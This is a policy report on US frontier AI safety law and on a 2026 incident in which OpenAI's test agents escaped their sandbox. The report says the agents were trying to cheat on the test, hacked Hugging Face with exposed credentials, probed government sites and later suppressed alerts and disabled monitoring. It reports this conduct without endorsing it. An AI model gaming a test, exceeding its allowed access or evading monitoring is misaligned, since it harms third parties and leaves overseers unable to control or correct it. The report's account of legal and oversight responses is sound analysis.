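The European Union postponed some of its AI rules under pressure but did not change the duties on frontier developers. The United States is a harder test of the claim that law resists commercial pressure better than pledges do, because most frontier developers are based there and lobby at every stage. No state is known to have repealed a frontier safety law. Pressure has mostly worked earlier, by getting the most expensive duties removed from bills before they took effect.

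### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but they imposed very different requirements on developers above it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
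|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| General duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training begins | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
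| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If the computing power for a model cost $1 billion, the fine for a first violation could reach $100 million, 100 times the limit in SB 53. The state could impose a fine that large only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

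SB 53 kept the published safety plan and the protection for whistleblowers, and it added some new reporting duties.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Other critics feared that developers would stop giving models away, since they cannot control what people do with a downloaded copy. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, called unusual. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener weakened the bill before it reached Governor Newsom, partly by accepting several of these changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

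Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, when a small model used in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. That is a real weakness in the bill, but SB 53 has it too, so his stated objection doesn't explain the difference between the two bills. Nobody can show that lobbying caused the veto, but the duties SB 53 left out were largely those that would have cost developers most.

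Pho reports that Wiener now says choosing the narrower law was a mistake. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the intrusion raised that risk, but it would at least have had to consider the question within 72 hours.

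### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul required removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced the bill's training-cost test with California's revenue test. In return, New York gained an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, a body that California lacks.

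Hochul had this leverage because she could have vetoed the bill, and New York governors often sign bills on condition that the legislature amends them. A bill can therefore change a great deal after legislators have voted for it. But the governor and both chambers had to agree to the change, whereas a company can rewrite its safety framework alone.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The largest threat to state laws has been pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

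| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the federal budget bill | Ten-year halt to enforcement | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and threats to states' grants | Signed, but cannot displace state law by itself |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Discussion draft |
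| September 2026 | Senate draft by Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune | Overrides state laws | Talks stalled |

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025. Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, then wrote a version with a funding condition. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) explains that states would have had to stop enforcing their AI rules if they took money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. A state legislature would have had to choose between keeping a safeguard and getting funds it needed, a choice like the one investors can give a company.

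Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that a single national standard would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" and keep the country ahead of its adversaries, StateScoop reported. The argument has some force for AI law in general, because states regulate uses as varied as hiring and deepfakes. It is weaker for frontier safety, because the three states that have frontier safety laws have very similar ones.

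The main Republican holdout, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, worried more about children and musicians than about catastrophic risk. She briefly accepted a five-year version with exceptions for them, then withdrew her support. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said in the Congressional Record (2025) that Congress could replace state laws with a national one, but that he saw no Republican interest in doing so. In early July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. Fewer senators cared about state AI laws than that margin suggests, because once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed there was little reason to defend a losing proposal. Two months later Cruz vowed to revive the ten-year moratorium, as Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*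 reported.

President Trump acted on his own that December with an executive order. It told the Department of Justice to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened grants to states with "cumbersome" rules. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) noted that the order could face legal challenges. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation, which exposed disagreements among Republicans (Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026)).

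The later proposals offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours of its release. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That complaint has some basis, because the US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk partly by a frontier system's "anticipated benefits", which developers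 tend to rate highly.

The Senate draft went further. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a law would displace SB 53 but could constrain developers more. Pre-emption weakens safety law only if the federal rules require less than the state rules they replace. The 2025 moratorium would have weakened it, because it would have blocked state rules without setting federal ones.

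### Whether any state law has been suspended

As of early December 2026, no court or federal agency is known to have suspended a state frontier safety law. The New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

Challengers to the frontier laws would probably argue that a state may not burden business in other states, or that it may not force companies to publish statements about risk. The first argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California set welfare standards for pork sold in the state even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Courts have not yet tested the second argument on safety frameworks.

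On this record, law has done better than pledges, since four companies had weakened their promises to pause by July 2026. But the comparison favours law because SB 53 is less than a year old and developers have had little reason to attack it. It lets them write their own rules, and its fines are small. They would have a much stronger motive to fight a statute in court or in Congress if it could stop a profitable release.

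Senate procedure also helps existing state laws survive. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block a bill to override those laws. A minority can also block a new safety bill, and in September 2026 a single senator did so.

### Two bills blocked in September 2026

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, each asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects.

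Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States, and the company, not the government, would have decided when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on 16 September. Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

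Paul had a fair point about the bill's wording, and he was not simply voting with the industry, since he had opposed the 2025 moratorium. But a computing threshold like California's would exclude most medical software, and adding one would not require years of study. The bill's other weakness is that a company under commercial pressure would control the switch.

Warner's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, was more ambitious. It would have created an AI Safety Board, required access to new models 45 days before release and set deadlines for reporting incidents. The wait would have been expensive, but it would have applied to every developer. In July, Warner had proposed government testing but only voluntary incident reports (Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026)).

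Cruz blocked Warner's bill on 29 September, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz was negotiating his own bill at the time, and one of his main aims was to override state laws. Warner's bill would have become law without doing that, which gave Cruz a reason to object whatever he thought of a safety board. The White House announced its voluntary accord with six developers the same day. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summed up House Speaker Mike Johnson's message as a pledge of "steady hands" but no legislation.

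One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so neither failure shows how many senators would have voted for the bills. The stalled talks between Cruz and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, are better evidence that Congress was far from agreement. Earlier that month, people involved had called their bill the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September Cruz was saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that a committee could not take it up until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

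None of these bills is known to have passed by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described proposals on kill switches and other subjects as still in committee. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though such a broad question doesn't show which rules people would accept. Cruz will probably lose his committee chair when Democrats control the new Congress, but a bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

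### Money on both sides

Ordinary lobbying is a small expense for these companies. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million.

The sums going into elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national AI policy in place of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

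The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Opponents of state regulation appear to have begun the election year with several times as much money as its supporters, but these figures mix money raised, planned and given, and they predate most of the 2026 campaign.

These opponents' spending did not achieve their main goal, the pre-emption of state AI laws. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) observed in April that such efforts had repeatedly failed despite the industry's allies in the White House. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributed the 2025 defeat to opposition within the Republican party. Spending may have more effect on what legislators are willing to propose. A state senator who saw a rich group campaign against Bores could leave the audits out of the next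 bill without anyone outside the senator's office knowing.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A year earlier, as legislators debated the bill, it had urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. The company proposed two:

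- SB 53 would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents.
- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop it getting around internal controls.

OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition matches what OpenAI's own models did to Hugging Face. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's own systems, and it would not close the law's gap on stolen model weights.

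The intrusion itself is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's change of position. The company had learned from experience that a model can do damage before its release, and it asked for a rule that would have covered the incident.

OpenAI may also have acted out of commercial self-interest. It was already paying for extra monitoring of its own models, and it would gain if the law made its rivals pay for it too. Even with that motive, the result would be a better law.

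A less generous reading is that OpenAI risked little by making the request. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI made its proposal, and legislators did not amend SB 53. The state's Department of Justice also opened its investigation into the company in August, so OpenAI had good reason to look cooperative. Axios had argued in April that AI companies can propose sweeping ideas, knowing they will probably go nowhere, and later claim to have warned Washington. Axios was writing about Congress, but its argument also fits a request made so late in California's session.

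OpenAI's position in Washington complicates all three explanations. In September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks. The draft bill from those talks would have overridden state AI laws. OpenAI could want a strong state law now and a single national law later without contradiction, and it had said since 2024 that it preferred federal rules. But if the Senate bill had passed, the company might never have had to comply with the amendments it requested.

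Most likely, the intrusion changed OpenAI's view of what the law should cover, and the company then asked for the version that suited it best. Its response to broader proposals will be more informative. The November recommendations from Newsom's agencies would restore much of SB 1047. If a bill along those lines appears in 2027, OpenAI will have to decide whether to support it.

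## The Hugging Face intrusion and which constraints acted

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, the company was subject to its own policies, California's AI safety law SB 53, two restructuring agreements and general consumer law. The intrusion, which led OpenAI to ask for a stronger SB 53, allows an unusually direct comparison of these constraints. OpenAI paused some training within weeks. SB 53 did not even require it to file a report. California sued four months later under laws written long before frontier AI existed.

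### What happened in July 2026

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models acted as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, and OpenAI meant them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, then used login details that other people had left exposed online. They were trying to cheat on the test and had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

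According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The dates below come from that post and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission |
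| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace unusual activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
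| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing services, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents also used accounts on four other companies' services. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

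OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to work out that its agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, and the first warning signs were almost eight weeks old. OpenAI probably missed its best opportunity to act on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when staff had identified the right test but decided to let it continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

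### What OpenAI's framework and committee did

The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI had argued in February that its duty to add misalignment safeguards for internal use applies only to models with long-range autonomy. It could also argue that testing a model is different from deploying it.

OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests involved in the intrusion. It estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the system with this incident in mind. Still, it suggests that the company had a useful safeguard but no rule that clearly required it to use the safeguard on these tests. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends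 beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

Most of what OpenAI did next was its own choice. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it. OpenAI lost no sales by doing this because it had never planned to release the model. The training pause was more expensive. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

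The framework had a clearer role in the slowdown on Astra, a more advanced model that had no part in the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development once the company could not rule out a Critical rating. The framework's main triggers are capability levels, so OpenAI had a written reason to slow down when a model approached one, but an escape from a test did not activate a trigger by itself.

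The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the intrusion and received regular briefings on the new controls. It is not known to have ordered either slowdown. Its clearest power, to halt a release, did not help with a research model.

OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to list their shares. In the two-developer example, the worst outcome for a company is to keep a costly safeguard when its rival does not, and OpenAI accepted something close to that. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The episode is good evidence that a company under intense public scrutiny will accept a delay of a few weeks, but weak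 evidence that it would give up its place at the frontier.

OpenAI stopped training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards and expected to pause again. OpenAI also decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

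The most specific change was a new rule for stopping tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring produces a top-priority alert and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, such an alert on 27 June would have stopped the test unless staff could rule out a problem. The rule is still voluntary, and OpenAI is free to change it.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

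OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of identifying it, but California law did not oblige the company to tell the state. Three of the four kinds of incident that the state's SB 53 covers require harm that the intrusion did not cause.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to question because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of its own staff. OpenAI also described the intrusion as a "warning shot" about loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it revealed no greater risk. But it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or did things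 that nobody was watching for. The state judged that the event did not meet the threshold.

KQED noted that, as a wider consequence, nobody in Sacramento or Washington knew how many similar incidents companies had kept to themselves. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, Pho reported, he was saying that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law over the original bill.

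### What the restructuring agreements added

The 2025 agreements gave California and Delaware a continuing relationship with OpenAI that other states lacked. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office could already meet regularly with the company's directors and executives, so it could ask about the intrusion without a subpoena. Those meetings evidently did not satisfy Bonta, since the California Department of Justice announced that his office served a subpoena on 30 September as part of a formal investigation.

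Delaware also issued an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Neither state is known to have accused OpenAI of breaking its agreement. A breach would be hard to prove from the intrusion alone, because the agreements mainly govern who controls OpenAI and how its directors decide safety questions. A state would need evidence of what the directors knew and considered.

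The agreements may give the states more leverage as OpenAI's stock market listing approaches. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Bonta to revisit the agreement and warned that OpenAI would otherwise remain a potential liability for investors. The coalition wants the agreement revisited, so its warning is partly advocacy. But investors would reasonably want to know whether the official who cleared the restructuring was satisfied with how it had worked.

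### Other states, private plaintiffs and Washington

On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to carry out complex hacking until it could show it had them under control.

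The demand to preserve records had some legal force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit. The request to stop testing was riskier, because OpenAI needs such tests to find out whether a model has become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Tests of this kind led it to slow down Astra four days later. The attorneys general would have let OpenAI resume once it had shown control, a sensible condition, but they did not say who would judge whether it had. OpenAI kept testing Astra's hacking ability and published results on 1 September.

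Alabama opened its own investigation on 21 August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Its subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act orders OpenAI to produce documents and covers the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The state did not need an AI law because its consumer law already lets the attorney general investigate suspected deception.

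On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that autonomous cyberattacks and similar events are widespread in the industry. Its examples include access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly made to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want court orders rather than damages, and the suit is not a class action. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, which may be hard for advocacy groups to show. If they succeed, the orders could bind five competitors, whereas California's own lawsuit is against OpenAI alone.

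The federal response has been weaker. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI, and OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement. No federal agency is known to have charged or sued OpenAI over the intrusion. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law mostly applies to intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

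Later incidents affected federal agencies. OpenAI's agents found developer keys for government data while searching a Department of Education website, though they gathered only public information. In another case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. President Trump nonetheless told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in August, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

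### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Because he named the foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee safety must answer for the same conduct as the business. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants so that the state can add people or companies it identifies later.

The case rests partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone. "Unlawful" can include a breach of another statute, so the state could argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not following its published framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

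Bonta also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. On this theory, everyone with an internet connection has to bear the risk of OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could answer that its agents harmed a few identifiable companies and that it has since tightened its controls. The state can reply by pointing to later problems. Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

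OpenAI has admitted some of the facts in the complaint, but the state still has to prove its account of what they mean.

| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Agents escaped through previously unknown flaws | The environment was exploitable and the attack "entirely foreseeable" |
| Warning signs | Some should have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
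| Monitoring | Some monitoring systems did not run on these tests | OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight |
| Discovery | An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack | OpenAI learned that it had lost control only from Hugging Face |

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the complaint's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which would leave at least 54 undisclosed.

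That gap does not prove deception by itself. No known law required OpenAI to publish every incident, and the total may include minor ones. In July, OpenAI said publicly that it had found "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services, which could be consistent with a later total of more than 80 incidents of all kinds. The state would have a stronger argument if OpenAI had implied that the 27 were a complete list, or had left out the most serious ones. Bonta says he cannot establish the full extent because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

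Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, to return any money it obtained improperly, and to give up profits from the violations. He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted:

- If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2).
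- If the violation were a misleading statement and the court counted 100,000 customers who received it, they would owe $500 million (100,000 × $2,500 × 2).

A court order to change its practices might matter more to OpenAI than either sum. A judge could, for example, require monitoring during every dangerous test. OpenAI already promises much of this voluntarily, but under an order it could no longer drop the safeguard when a rival moved ahead.

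### How a safety promise becomes evidence of deception

Consumer law lets the state compare what a company told people with what it did, even though publishing a voluntary pledge does not by itself create a contract with the public. If a company tells customers that staff monitor every dangerous test and then runs some tests unmonitored, the state can argue that the company misled customers about itself or its product, and ask a court for penalties. The state cannot use consumer law to argue that the company promised too little.

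Florida used consumer law in this way before the intrusion. On 1 June it sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, alleging that the company had falsely assured them the product was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. The suit also names Altman personally and includes deception and nuisance claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California has applied the same approach to risks from testing, which fall mostly on people who may never have used OpenAI's products. California's case is less conventional because consumer law usually protects buyers.

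The wording of a promise affects how easily it can support a deception claim. The examples below are invented.

| Statement | When it could be deceptive |
|---|---|
| "We monitor every dangerous test." | The company leaves some tests unmonitored |
| "We will monitor every dangerous test." | The company never meant to do so, or stopped and let people go on believing it |
| "We aim to improve our monitoring." | The company had no such aim, which is very hard to prove |

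A company that wants to limit its legal liability has an incentive to prefer the last sentence in this table. It may replace facts with aims, publish fewer details about its tests and describe every safeguard as subject to change. SB 53 already encourages vague promises in safety frameworks, and consumer law extends that incentive to blog posts, interviews and sales material.

It could also discourage companies from investigating and disclosing their failures. OpenAI published a detailed report on the intrusion, and Bonta cited its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor watching this case might decide to write less down, which would reduce lawsuits over broken promises but also leave outsiders knowing less about the danger.

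These risks are limited because a company that wants to sell AI to banks and hospitals has to tell them something about safety, and SB 53 and the EU's rules require frontier developers to document their precautions. Even a company that had never mentioned monitoring could also face a nuisance claim. If courts accept that theory, staying silent will protect a developer less than it would under consumer law alone.

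### OpenAI's reply and where the proceedings stand

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what happened, including publishing technical and independent reports. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced on the day of the lawsuit that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

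The nonprofits' lawsuit makes similar allegations against four of OpenAI's competitors, which gives some support to the complaint that OpenAI was singled out. If the whole industry has struggled to contain its models, a court may be slower to find OpenAI's precautions unreasonable. But this would not excuse a false statement about those precautions. The promise to admit outside evaluators is useful but, as far as is known, still voluntary.

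No court or agency is known to have made a finding against OpenAI over the intrusion by early December 2026.

| Proceeding | Latest known step | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | Sent 3 August | No joint lawsuit known |
| Alabama investigation | Subpoena announced 21 August | No finding known |
| EU AI Office inquiry | Requests for information disclosed in October | No fine or order known |
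| Delaware investigation | Subpoena reported 2 November | No finding known |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers | Complaint dated 12 November | No ruling known |
| California lawsuit | Filed 16 November | No ruling known |

If California's case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can demand internal records and question staff under oath. It could then learn what happened in the undisclosed incidents, who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and whether anyone at OpenAI had warned that the company's public assurances were wrong.
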